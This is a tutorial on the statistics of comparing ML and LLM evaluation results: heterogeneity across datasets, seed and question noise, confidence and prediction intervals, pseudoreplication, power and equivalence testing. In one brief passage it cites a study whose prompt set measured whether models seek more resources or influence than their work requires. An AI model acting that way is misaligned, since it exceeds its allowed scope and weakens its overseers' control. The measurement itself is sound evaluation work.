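| Dataset | Panel minus single model (points) | 95% interval | Standard error | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | +8.5 | +4.5 to +12.4 | 2.0 | 15.3 |
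| Composed | +2.0 | +0.8 to +3.5 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| RAGTruth | +2.0 | −0.2 to +4.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| HaluEval | +0.5 | −1.9 to +2.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| WiCE | −2.0 | −3.9 to 0.0 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| SciFact | −4.4 | −6.9 to −2.0 | 1.3 | 16.1 |

In the debate comparison, the mean difference is +1.1 points and the standard deviation across datasets is 4.4, while most of the standard errors are close to 1 point. Q is about 44 on 5 degrees of freedom, well above the 11.1 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the true difference were the same on every dataset, chance would produce a Q this high less than once in ten million comparisons. This is strong evidence that the tasks differ, even though the standard deviation is only four times the mean, compared with twelve times in the invented table.

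A single unusual dataset could cause a high Q, which can be checked by leaving out each dataset in turn. Q never falls below 25, and the threshold for five datasets is 9.5. Composed and WiCE are not independent, because Ji built Composed by joining claims from WiCE, but Q is still about 37 without Composed. The mean is much less stable, changing from +1.1 to −0.4 without VitaminC.

The DerSimonian-Laird method, the usual way to estimate tau, gives about 3 points. Subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the six differences and taking the square root gives about 4. Statisticians have not settled which estimator works best for which data, and six datasets are too few to choose between these two. By either estimate, the typical variation between datasets is about three or four times the mean difference.

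Heterogeneity can be high even when all the effects have the same sign. *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis* (2026) combined eight collections of speech recordings to test a measure of speech disorder severity. It reports an I², the share of variation in observed effects beyond noise, of 87% to 92%, compared with 89% for the debate comparison. In the speech study, the correlation varied in strength but was negative in all eight collections, so the average still gave the right direction. In the debate comparison, the average of +1.1 points describes neither VitaminC nor SciFact.

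Ji's breakdown by type of claim suggests why the effects differ. On VitaminC, the single model accepted 58% of the supported claims, and the panel accepted 76%. On SciFact, the share fell from 70% with the single model to 63% with the panel. Ji proposes that the panel mostly changes how readily the system accepts a claim, which helps when it offsets the single model's most common mistake and hurts otherwise. Ji came up with this explanation after seeing the results, so it would need testing on new datasets.

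The SciFact result also depends on the order in which the agents speak. Ji ran all six orders and averaged the results. The panel's accuracy on SciFact ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending on the order, and the single model scored 81.3%, so the panel with the best order was only 0.1 points behind. On VitaminC, the panel beat the single model by at least 7 points in every order.

The single model was GPT-5 mini and the panel used GPT-5.5 Chat, so the differences combine the effect of debate with the effect of changing the model. Ji calls this the study's largest limitation, and it means the results don't show that debate itself causes opposite effects. When Ji replaced GPT-5 mini with a reasoning model on three datasets, the gain of 8.5 points on VitaminC became a loss of 1.3. However, the accuracies reported for this second comparison don't match the reported differences. The accuracies imply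 a loss of 5.6 points on VitaminC and gains rather than losses on the other two datasets. The VitaminC result reverses under either set of figures. Isolating the effect of debate would require comparing the panel with a single GPT-5.5 Chat judge.

### Noise from the answers and noise from the questions

The debate intervals and the standard deviations in the invented table measure different kinds of noise. Ji calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling examples from each dataset. The invented evaluation uses the same items for every seed, so its standard deviations do not measure how the result would change with different items.

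Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls variation in a model's answers prediction noise and variation from the choice of questions data noise. For the difference between models A and B, the two variances add up:

total variance = variance of the expected difference between questions + average variance of the difference on a fixed question

The first term is data noise and the second is prediction noise. If a reader cares only about these exact questions, such as a list of famous unsolved problems, only prediction noise matters. Usually the questions are meant to measure a wider ability, so both matter.

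If the noise variance comes from seeds alone, a high Q may mean that the effect really differs between six particular sets of 200 questions. Some of that difference could disappear with another 200 questions from each benchmark. To conclude that the effect depends on the kind of task, a reader needs standard errors that include data noise as well as seed noise. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, includes both by combining the variance between the average scores on its 1,000 items with the variance between runs on each item.

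Wang measured both kinds of noise for many pairs of models and found that prediction noise was usually greater. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. It was about a sixth for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems. In that case, averaging 36 answers per question would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer per question. Repeated runs can therefore make comparisons between closely related methods much more precise.

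The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on how researchers sample the answers. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, although total noise was similar. All of Wang's data come from tests that score answers as correct or incorrect, so the pattern may not hold for other metrics.

Wang also offers a rule of thumb for papers that report no error bars. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference between two models is roughly √(p(1 − p) / N), where p is the accuracy and N is the number of questions. At 50% accuracy on 200 questions, this is 3.5 percentage points, which is larger than many of the gaps in a typical results table.

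Results on individual questions can also give a much better estimate of prediction noise than the five overall scores. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, Wang found that the estimate based on overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the one based on individual questions. This matters because part of the scatter in d_z comes from error in estimating the standard deviation in its denominator. If that standard deviation were known exactly, the scatter with five seeds and no effect would fall from 0.63 to 0.45.

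This shortcut works when answers are sampled independently for each question, but not when a seed controls training, because a single training run affects every answer. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, using the usual question-level test. If that test accounted for all the noise, about 5% of the pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. On one question-answering benchmark, significant differences were more common than expected, so question-level error bars were too narrow to cover the variation from retraining. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, they were less common than expected.

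### Comparing a model with itself

All these calculations rely on assumptions about the noise, and researchers can check those assumptions by comparing a model with itself. The true difference is then zero on every question, so any measured difference is noise. What Wang calls data noise is also zero, because the expected score on each question is the same on both sides.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, included this test in a study of whether fine-tuning makes models less safe. Each of 40 combinations of model and settings answered every question twice. One set of 180 prompts tested whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its work required. On this set, two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which matches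 the expected 5%. This happened once on one of the other two sets of questions and never on the other.

The intervals therefore seem to be about the right width for repeated sampling. Kaplan also found that the unmodified model's results varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, which would not show up in two samples from the same server. In a separate check, the grading model contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability. Most of the rest came from the tested models' own randomness, so adding questions would improve precision more than finding a better grader.

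Rerunning an unchanged system can change how we interpret a result. In Ji's study, rewriting the skeptic's instructions raised the panel's accuracy by 5.8 points on 120 new examples, but repeated runs of the original panel on the same number of examples differed by about 3.3 points. A second test of the rewrite gave a 5.0-point gain, but Ji still describes the improvement as exploratory.

For the invented evaluation, the equivalent check would be to run method B with five more seeds on each task and calculate the same summary line for the new runs against B's original runs. This would take 30 more runs, half as many as the original comparison. If the standard deviation of d_z across tasks again came out near 0.6, noise between seeds would be enough to explain the spread in the original line. The raw differences are harder to compare this way. A and B shared seeds, which cancelled some of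 the noise, but the two sets of B runs must use different seeds because runs with the same seed may come out identical. The differences in percentage points could therefore vary more for B against B than for A against B, even when A and B are equally good.

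## Put an interval around the mean effect

If a paper prints the invented result as "0.05 ± 0.60", the 0.60 is the standard deviation across tasks, not a confidence interval for the mean. If a study were repeated many times and a 95% confidence interval calculated each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. To calculate one for the mean effect, a reader must first convert the standard deviation into a standard error.

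### What the "±" could mean

Machine-learning papers use the same symbol for the standard deviation and the standard error, and both are useful. *Error bars*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, suggests the standard deviation for showing how much a newly trained model is likely to differ from the average, and the standard error for showing how precisely a test set measures one model's performance. Under the conference checklist reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), authors may use either but should state which one they use and what source of variation it covers.

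AI companies often don't explain what their "±" or error bars mean. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found that almost all the error bars they publish show one standard error, usually without a clear label. Scale AI prints scores with an undefined "±". Anthropic has said that its error bars come from resampling within problems, but not whether they are standard errors or confidence intervals. This happens in other fields too. *Reporting the standard error of the mean* counted 9 articles out of 189 in one journal of manual medicine that did not adequately define "±".

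For the invented line, the 95% interval for the mean runs from −0.58 to +0.68 if 0.60 is a standard deviation, and from −1.49 to +1.59 if it is a standard error. A reader who has the six task effects can tell which it is by calculating their standard deviation.

### From the standard deviation to an interval

With six tasks, the standard error of the mean is 0.60 / √6, or about 0.24. If researchers knew the true standard deviation, the 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean. In practice they have only an estimate from six values, which could easily be too small, so they need a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends the t multiplier for fewer than about 30 observations. Six tasks have five degrees of freedom, which gives a multiplier of 2.57:

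0.05 ± 2.57 × 0.244 = −0.58 to +0.68

Using 1.96 instead would give an interval of −0.43 to +0.53. Intervals calculated that way from six tasks would contain the true mean only about 89% of the time, even if the data were normally distributed.

The interval of −0.58 to +0.68 is consistent with an average advantage for method B of more than half a standard deviation, no average difference, or an average advantage for method A of about two thirds of a standard deviation. It is evidence only against an average effect of 0.8 or more in either direction. Hedges' correction for the small number of seeds narrows the interval to −0.46 to +0.54.

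The same calculation works for the raw differences. Their mean is −0.62 points and their standard deviation across tasks is 2.2 points, so the standard error is 2.2 / √6, or 0.90 points. The 95% interval runs from about −2.9 to +1.7 points, so the average advantage could be anywhere from almost three points for method B to almost two points for method A. Someone who would switch methods for a gain of one point can't decide from these results.

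The table below shows how the number of tasks affects the interval. The middle column gives the interval's half-width, in units of the standard deviation across tasks. The last column gives the share of "mean ± one standard error" ranges that would contain the true mean.

| Tasks | Reach of the 95% interval (standard deviations) | Coverage of ± one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 58% |
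| 6 | 1.05 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.72 | 66% |
| 20 | 0.47 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 68% |

With six tasks, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation happens to be almost the same as the 95% interval, so a reader who mistook "0.05 ± 0.60" for that interval would be nearly right. With three tasks, the same mistake would make the interval far too narrow, and with twenty, twice as wide as it should be. As for the last column, *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* gives the same 58% for three observations and 68% for large samples, and points out that a range of one standard error therefore has no fixed meaning.

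### What counts as one observation

The invented evaluation produced 30 paired differences, but the standard error divides 0.60 by √6, for the six tasks, because the five seeds on each task share that task. If method A happens to suit Task 1, all five seeds will tend to favour A, and running five more would not show whether A suits other tasks. Dividing by √30 instead would make the estimate look much more precise than it is. The standard error would fall to 0.11 and the interval would run from about −0.17 to +0.27, which would seem to rule out anything but a small effect.

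Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. Krishnamachari's example is a student who simulates a million data packets in one run of one network and reports a sample size of a million. The packets are repeated measurements of a single independent observation. Krishnamachari advises finding the level at which the conditions are independent, reducing the data to one number for each unit at that level, and calculating the standard error from those numbers. *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* recommends the same for biology and adds that this method often gives the same answer as more complicated models.

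The value of extra seeds depends on the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. If it is ρ and each task has m seeds, then N runs are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent observations. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of prediction methods on changing data, had 8 tasks with 50 seeds each and an intraclass correlation of 0.675. Its 400 runs were worth about 12 independent observations. In the invented table, ρ is only about 0.11 for the raw differences, because the seeds are so noisy, and the 30 differences are worth about 21. Six tasks are too few to estimate ρ well, though, so the safer course is to work with the six task means.

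Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, do this well. They compared coding agents that had only a code-running tool with agents that had other sets of tools, on 93 computing problems and 100 software-repair problems. Each agent attempted each problem with three seeds under every set of tools. They averaged the three seeds before subtracting, which gave one difference per problem. They then divided the standard deviation of those differences by the square root of the number of problems, 93 or 100, rather than the number of runs. With that many problems the t multiplier is 1.98 or 1.99, so using 1.96 instead makes little difference.

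Yang and colleagues use "task" to mean a single problem, not a whole benchmark. Their intervals therefore support claims about more problems of the same kind, but not about other benchmarks, however many problems of one kind they test. For example, with Claude Code, the single tool cut costs by 24.6% on the computing problems. On the repair problems, the average cost was 14.4% higher, though that increase was not statistically significant.

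Treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent can make an interval too narrow. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran each of 15 tasks five times, and intervals that treated every attempt as independent would typically have been about 1.5 times narrower than intervals based on tasks. Sometimes even the task is too small a unit. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents on 201 tasks built from 47 templates, and its intervals treat the templates as the independent units because tasks from one template work in the same way. In an evaluation with six benchmarks, a reader should check whether any of them share questions or a common source.

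### These six tasks, or tasks like them

Dividing by √6 is right if the claim is about tasks in general. But a company that tests a model on its own six office jobs may care only about those six. In that case, the only uncertainty is how much the averages would change with new seeds.

For this narrower claim, the standard error comes from the variation between seeds within each task. In the invented table, the standard deviations of the paired differences are 2, 2, 2, 4, 5 and 6 points. Squaring each and dividing by five gives the noise variance of each task's mean. These variances add up to 17.8, and dividing the square root of that sum by six gives a standard error of 0.70 points. With about 14 degrees of freedom, the multiplier is about 2.14.

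| Claim about the mean raw difference | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| These six tasks, new seeds | 0.70 | −2.1 to +0.9 |
| Tasks like these six | 0.90 | −2.9 to +1.7 |

The wider interval already includes seed noise, because the noise in each task's mean contributes to the standard deviation across tasks. For mean d_z, the two standard errors are almost equal, at about 0.26 for these six tasks and 0.24 for tasks like them. A claim about similar tasks can't be more certain than a claim about these six. Its standard error is smaller here only because the six values of d_z happened to vary slightly less than seed noise alone would predict.

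Both standard errors will be too small if the tasks share seed noise, which can happen when the same five trained models are evaluated on all six tasks. For the claim about these six tasks, averaging the six differences for each seed and calculating the standard error from the five averages fixes the problem. The broader claim needs a statistical model with separate terms for tasks and seeds.

The gap between the two claims grows when the tasks really differ, as they did in Ji's comparison of a debate panel with a single model. The panel's mean lead was 1.1 points. Based on the uncertainty within each of the six datasets, the 95% interval runs from about +0.1 to +2.1. The panel therefore seems slightly better on these six, although the true interval is probably a little wider because two of the datasets overlap. For datasets like these six, the interval runs from −3.5 to +5.7. Larger samples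 from the same six datasets would narrow the first interval towards a single value but barely change the second.

Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, found a similar gap with many more tasks. They reanalysed models trained to find names in text, using 61 datasets in 51 languages. In one comparison, a lead of 12.2 points on the F1 score was about 42 standard errors from zero when they kept the datasets fixed, but only 3.6 when they drew 10 of the 61 datasets at random each time. Averaging over fewer datasets would account for a drop by a factor of about 2.5, and the rest comes from variation in the lead between datasets.

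An even narrower claim is about the score on an exact list of tasks, settings and seeds. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) builds intervals for this score when researchers can complete only some of the planned runs. Once they complete every run, they know this score exactly, but they have learned only about that list.

Most researchers who propose a method want to claim that it works on tasks in general, so they need the wider interval. Even that interval is optimistic, because it treats the six tasks as a random sample from a larger population, and researchers usually choose benchmarks that are well known, cheap to run or suited to their method. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* resamples whole tasks but still treats its intervals as descriptions of its own task set, which is sensible for any evaluation whose tasks were not a random sample.

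### What to expect on a seventh task

Someone thinking of using method A on a new task may care less about the average than about that one task. A prediction interval gives a range for a single new result. It has to allow for the variation between individual results as well as for the uncertainty in the mean, so the standard deviation is multiplied by √(1 + 1/6) instead of being divided by √6:

0.05 ± 2.57 × 0.60 × √(1 + 1/6) = about −1.6 to +1.7

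This is the range for the d_z that researchers would observe on a seventh task of the same kind with five seeds. It is more than two and a half times as wide as the interval for the mean, and in raw units it runs from about −6.7 to +5.5 points. The results on the six tasks are therefore almost no help in predicting which method will do better on the next one.

Adding tasks would shrink the interval for the mean towards a single value, but the prediction interval would stay wide. With 100 tasks and the same standard deviation, the interval for the mean would be about ±0.12 and the prediction interval would still be about ±1.2. The interval for the mean can therefore be narrow and around zero even when effects on individual tasks are large.

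Much of the predicted variation could be seed noise. A prediction for the true effect on a seventh task would leave out this noise and use only tau, the variation in the true effects. Because tau is estimated at zero, the prediction interval would be no wider than the interval for the mean. That would be far too narrow, since the data are also compatible with a tau above 1.

### Evidence that the usual intervals are too narrow

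Bowyer and colleagues tested interval formulas on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, where they knew each model's true accuracy. They counted how often each formula's intervals contained that accuracy. The standard formula, with a multiplier of 1.96, did badly on small benchmarks, and even with 100 questions its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed questions and recalculates the score, also contained the true accuracy too rarely.

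The standard formula fails most visibly at extreme scores. If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval is 100% to 100%. Wilson's interval, which is designed for proportions, gives 84% to 100%. In the simulations, Wilson's formula and a Bayesian method both had close to the right coverage for a single model. The Bayesian method also worked for paired comparisons and grouped questions, where the simpler alternatives did not.

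These simulations concern right-or-wrong answers, not averages of d over tasks, and the standard formula that Bowyer and colleagues criticise does not use the t multiplier. The results apply most directly to each task's error bars when a benchmark has few questions. The main tests of the Bayesian method generated and analysed the data under the same assumptions, which favours that method. When Bowyer and colleagues changed how they generated the data, the Bayesian method's coverage generally remained at least as good as the standard formula's.

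Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied a case closer to averaging over six tasks. GSM-Symbolic is a mathematics benchmark with many versions of each question, all built from one template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from it and measured how much a model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Intervals that treated the problems as independent hardly changed in width, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

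The usual fix is to resample whole templates instead of single problems, but this works only with enough templates. Qiu also tried it on SWE-bench Verified, whose software problems come from 12 code repositories.

| Sample | Sources | Coverage of 95% intervals from resampling sources |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GSM-Symbolic problems | 10 templates | 85% |
| 40 SWE-bench problems | 2 repositories | 53% |
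| 40 SWE-bench problems | 1 repository | 0% |

If a bootstrap resamples repositories and there is only one, every resample contains the same problems and the interval has zero width. Resampling six tasks gives an interval with some width, but it is still too narrow. For the invented values of d_z, it would run from roughly −0.39 to +0.49, about 30% narrower than the t interval. Krishnamachari notes that the bootstrap assumes the sample is representative of the population, which a sample of six tasks rarely is.

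### Remedies and what they assume

The t interval is the simplest interval for a mean over a few tasks. It assumes that the task effects are independent and roughly normal, and six values are too few to check this. Occasional extreme values in both directions tend to make the interval too wide, and a long tail on one side can make it miss the true mean too often.

A single extreme task can also distort the interval. Suppose method B led by 14.2 points on Task 6 instead of 4.2. The mean would move further in B's favour, from −0.62 to −2.28 points, but the interval would widen to between −8.6 and +4.0. The largest advantage for A within the interval would therefore rise from 1.7 points to 4.0, even though A had done much worse. In such a case, the individual results are more informative than the interval. Yang and colleagues had a few extremely expensive problems in their data, so they added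 a rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values but does not give an interval for the mean.

A Bayesian model can estimate the average effect and the variation between tasks together. It requires a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data. With hundreds of tasks, the prior for the variation would matter little, but with six it can noticeably change the width of the interval. Researchers who use such a model should show the result under more than one reasonable prior.

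Qiu instead estimates the intraclass correlation, ρ, from earlier results on the same benchmark or from a pilot study, then multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is now the number of problems per source. For ten templates with ten problems each, ρ was 0.74 and the interval became 2.8 times as wide. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the GSM-Symbolic samples that drew several problems per template, and to about 95% on SWE-bench, even with one repository.

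The method assumes that the correlation in the earlier data also holds for the new evaluation. On SWE-bench, that correlation varied about tenfold between systems. The method also failed for a different metric, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct, where coverage was as low as 76%. A team comparing two methods on six tasks could similarly take the variation between tasks from earlier comparisons of similar methods, but it would first need evidence that the new methods vary to a similar degree.

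An interval doesn't account for mistakes in the scoring, and more runs only make the wrong figures look more precise. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found that one evaluation had been checking the wrong version of a database. After the correction, the agents' success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and a different agent ranked first.

If the scoring is sound, the most dependable way to narrow the interval is to add tasks. With a standard deviation of 0.60, narrowing it to ±0.20 would take about 37 tasks. Adding seeds is often easier, but how much it helps depends on tau. If the true effect were the same on every task, going from five seeds to twenty would typically narrow the interval for six tasks to about ±0.25. If tau were 0.5, even unlimited seeds would leave it at about ±0.5.

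## Test whether the effect is too small to matter

The 95% interval for the invented mean d contains zero, so the difference between the methods is not statistically significant (t = 0.20, p = 0.85). In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of ten years of statistical reform, Patra and Jha (2026) treat "not significant", "exactly zero" and "negligible" as three different claims. Showing that an effect is negligible requires a separate test.

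### What six tasks could have detected

Power is the chance that a test finds a difference when the true difference has a given size. The table below assumes six tasks, a true standard deviation of 0.60 across tasks and the usual two-sided t-test at the 5% level.

| True mean d | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.86 | 80% |

If method A were truly better by an average of 0.2, nine out of ten such studies would miss it. Most would miss even a "medium" advantage of 0.5. The non-significant result is therefore only weak evidence against effects of that size.

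A study's minimum detectable effect is the effect it would detect 80% of the time. In large samples this equals 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the significance threshold and 0.84 for 80% power. With six tasks, the t-test has a higher threshold and the multiplier is about 3.5, so a standard error of 0.245 gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.86.

Some researchers calculate power for the effect they observed, but this adds no information beyond the p-value, which determines it. For the invented mean of 0.05, observed power is about 5%. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, warns against using observed power to argue that a ranking is right or wrong. Kotawala instead asks how many questions a benchmark would need to detect a gap of the displayed size 80% of the time, and calls the gap "unresolved" if the benchmark has fewer.

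On one public leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons between five models were unresolved, including all seven with gaps of up to 2 percentage points. None of the 23 comparisons with gaps above 5 points were unresolved. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, 4 of the 9 gaps between adjacently ranked models in the top ten were unresolved. This rose to 6 when Kotawala allowed for questions on the same subject being related.

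Kotawala stresses that an unresolved gap does not mean the models are equal. Such a gap can even be statistically significant. Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differed by 0.46 points on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, with a p-value of 0.049 by one standard test and 0.054 by another, but the benchmark had only about half the questions needed to detect a gap that size reliably.

The measure is less useful for planning when the observed gap is close to zero. Two neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro were 0.08 points apart, and resolving that gap would take more than ten million questions. Similarly, the invented evaluation would need over 1,100 tasks to detect a mean d of 0.05. Few people would care about an effect that small, so a new study should be large enough to detect the smallest effect that matters, regardless of what the first study observed.

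Researchers can mistake "no difference found" for "no effect" even when they have measured their noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports a standard deviation of 4.4 points between training seeds and concludes that differences between single runs are noise. Yet one of its sections is headed "Data selection does nothing", based on a score of 69.5 with 15,607 carefully selected training examples and 69.0 with the same number of random ones. If each score came from a single run, seed noise alone would give the difference a standard deviation of about 6 points. The comparison could then miss an effect of several points in either direction.

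### The equivalence test, step by step

An ordinary test measures the evidence against the assumption that there is no effect. In an equivalence test, the starting assumption is instead that the effect is large enough to matter. The standard version consists of two one-sided tests (TOST).

The researchers first fix the smallest effect of interest, which becomes the margin. Suppose they chose a mean d of 0.2 in either direction before running the invented evaluation. They then test whether the mean is above −0.2 and whether it is below +0.2:

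(0.05 + 0.20) / 0.245 = 1.02, one-sided p = 0.18

(0.05 − 0.20) / 0.245 = −0.61, one-sided p = 0.28

The methods count as equivalent on average only if both p-values are below 0.05, and neither is. The evaluation therefore hasn't ruled out an advantage of 0.2 for either A or B.

Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin gives the same answer. The level is 90% because each of the two tests leaves 5% at one end. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, since the true mean cannot be beyond both limits at once. With five degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.02:

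0.05 ± 2.02 × 0.245 = −0.44 to +0.54

The interval contains zero and extends past the margin on both sides, so the evaluation has shown neither a difference nor equivalence and is inconclusive.

This study's interval extends 0.49 on either side of the mean, more than twice the margin. To pass the test, the six effects would have needed a standard deviation below about 0.24. With a true standard deviation of 0.60, the study had less than a 1% chance of passing even if the methods were exactly equal on average.

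An effect can also be statistically significant and too small to matter. In Ji's comparison of a debate panel with a single model, the 90% interval for the mean over the six datasets runs from about +0.2 to +2.0 points. It excludes zero and just fits inside a margin of 2 points, so a researcher who had chosen that margin beforehand could have concluded that the panel was better on average, but by too little to matter. That conclusion would apply only to the average, because the panel was far ahead on one dataset and well behind on another. Each dataset would need its own equivalence test.

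With enough data, an equivalence test can show that an effect is too small to matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether eight language models could tell when someone had altered their internal activations. It measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher detection score to an altered run than to an unaltered one, where 50% is chance. Across 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUROC was about 50.07%, and the equivalence test put the advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points.

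Ferrara also ran a positive control, which checks that a method can detect an effect when there is one. A model fine-tuned to report such alterations scored nearly 100%, so a faulty measurement does not explain the null result. The null result applies to the models' yes-or-no answers. One model gave the same answer every time, but its stated confidence distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 64.7%.

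### Choosing the margin

The margin should be based on the decision that depends on the result, not on Cohen's label of "small" for a d of 0.2. Patra and Jha describe a school district considering a reading app. Before the study, the district decides that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the licences and the teachers' time. A team comparing language models could do the same with running costs. A one-point gain may not be worth having if method A doubles the cost of each answer, but it would be if it came from a free change to the prompt.

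Sometimes only one direction matters. If A is much cheaper than B, for example, the team may only need to show that A is not worse than B by more than the margin. This non-inferiority test uses only one of the two one-sided tests. The invented evaluation would fail it too, because the lower end of its 90% interval is −0.44.

When every task reports accuracy, it is usually better to set the margin in raw units than in d. On Task 1 of the invented table, where the paired differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, a d_z of 0.2 is a difference of 0.4 points. On Task 6 it is 1.2 points. A single margin in d_z therefore allows a difference three times as large on Task 6, only because the paired differences vary more on that task.

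In raw units, the invented example has a mean of −0.62 points, with a 90% interval from −2.4 to +1.2. It fails the equivalence test with a margin of either 1 or 2 points because the interval extends below −2.

If the tasks use different metrics, a team can set a margin for each task in that task's units and divide each difference by that margin. A value of 1 then means "just large enough to matter" on every task, and the values can be averaged. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives the example that two points of accuracy and two points of CIDEr, a metric for image captions, are unrelated quantities, so a margin for one can't be used to set a margin for the other.

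The invented evaluation would pass with a margin of 2.5 points, but choosing that margin after seeing the interval would defeat the purpose of the test, because any study passes if its margin is wide enough. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied what happens when researchers replace a language model that scores research proposals with a newer version. For each null result, they report the smallest margin that would have passed. Because this margin comes from the data, they call it an exclusion bound and do not claim equivalence.

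For example, giving both versions the same facts about each proposal changed the gap between their scores by 0.06 standard deviations, and the test excluded changes of 0.143 or more. Readers can compare this bound with the margin that suits their purpose. The corresponding bound for the invented mean d is 0.54.

A wide bound means the study has settled very little. Zhang and Yang found in an exploratory analysis that listing a proposal's known flaws narrowed the gap between versions by 0.21 standard deviations more than a placebo list did. They repeated the test with another pair of models and 33 proposals, and got an estimate of −0.08 with an exclusion bound of ±0.427. In an appendix, they say this result should count as inconclusive rather than null because the bound is larger than any margin they could defend.

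The main text nevertheless calls the replication a null result and concludes that the effect is at best specific to certain pairs of models. The replication's 95% interval runs from −0.49 to +0.33, which includes 0.21, so "inconclusive", the term used in the appendix, is more accurate.

Most claims of equivalence come without a margin. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed language model, one altered to need less memory and computing power, performs as well as the original. None stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible" or "matches", and the other six gave a measured result rather than a tolerance. One company declined to set a threshold in its documentation because "users might have different tolerances on accuracy impact". Tolerances do differ, but that is a reason to publish an interval that users can compare with their own margins.

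Singh's audit also shows how much the result depends on the margin. With a 2-point margin for every claim, one of 12 evaluations seemed too small to support its claim. When Singh instead set each source's margin to the largest difference that source had reported, five of the 12 seemed too small. Singh later withdrew this version because nobody had adopted those measured differences as tolerances, and returned to the 2-point margin. In the final audit, one of 11 evaluations was too small to support its claim.

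### How many tasks and seeds it would take

The variance of the mean effect is

variance of the mean = (tau² + seed variance) / number of tasks

Tau is the standard deviation of the true effects across tasks, and the seed variance is the noise in one task's estimated effect. The standard error is the square root of this variance.

Suppose the true mean is zero and the researchers want an 80% chance of passing. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The estimate itself will fall within 1.28 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. The interval will therefore fit inside the margin 80% of the time if the margin is 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors. Rearranging gives

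number of tasks = (2.93 / margin)² × (tau² + seed variance)

For a margin of 0.2, the first factor is about 214. The invented effects have a variance of 0.60², or 0.36, which includes tau² and seed variance. With five seeds per task, the study would need 214 × 0.36, or about 77 tasks.

If all of that spread is seed noise, more seeds would sharply reduce the number of tasks. With twenty seeds, the variance of d_z when there is no effect is 0.056, which gives 214 × 0.056, or about 12 tasks. The next table gives the number of tasks for other combinations, using the theoretical seed variance.

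| Seeds per task | tau = 0 | tau = 0.3 | tau = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86 | 105 | 140 |
| 10 | 28 | 47 | 82 |
| 20 | 12 | 32 | 66 |
| 50 | 5 | 24 | 58 |

The first entry is 86 and not 77 because theory predicts slightly more seed noise than the invented table happened to show.

Whether to add seeds or tasks depends on tau. If tau is zero, twelve tasks with twenty seeds each take 240 paired runs, compared with 430 for 86 tasks with five seeds each. If tau is 0.5, using twenty seeds per task takes 1,320 paired runs, compared with 700 for five seeds per task. The six invented tasks are compatible with either value. A sensible next step would be to run fifteen more seeds on each of those tasks, which would take 90 paired runs. If the standard deviation across tasks fell from 0.60 to around 0.24, seed noise would probably explain most of the original spread. If it stayed near 0.60, the team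 would need many more tasks.

These numbers rest on several approximations:

- They use the normal distribution. Student's t raises the 77 tasks to about 79 and the 12 to about 14.
- They assume a true mean of zero. If the true mean were 0.05, the 77 tasks would become about 100, and if it were 0.1, about 220.
- The seed variances are exact only when the true effect on every task is zero, so the columns for a tau of 0.3 and 0.5 are too low, especially with five seeds.
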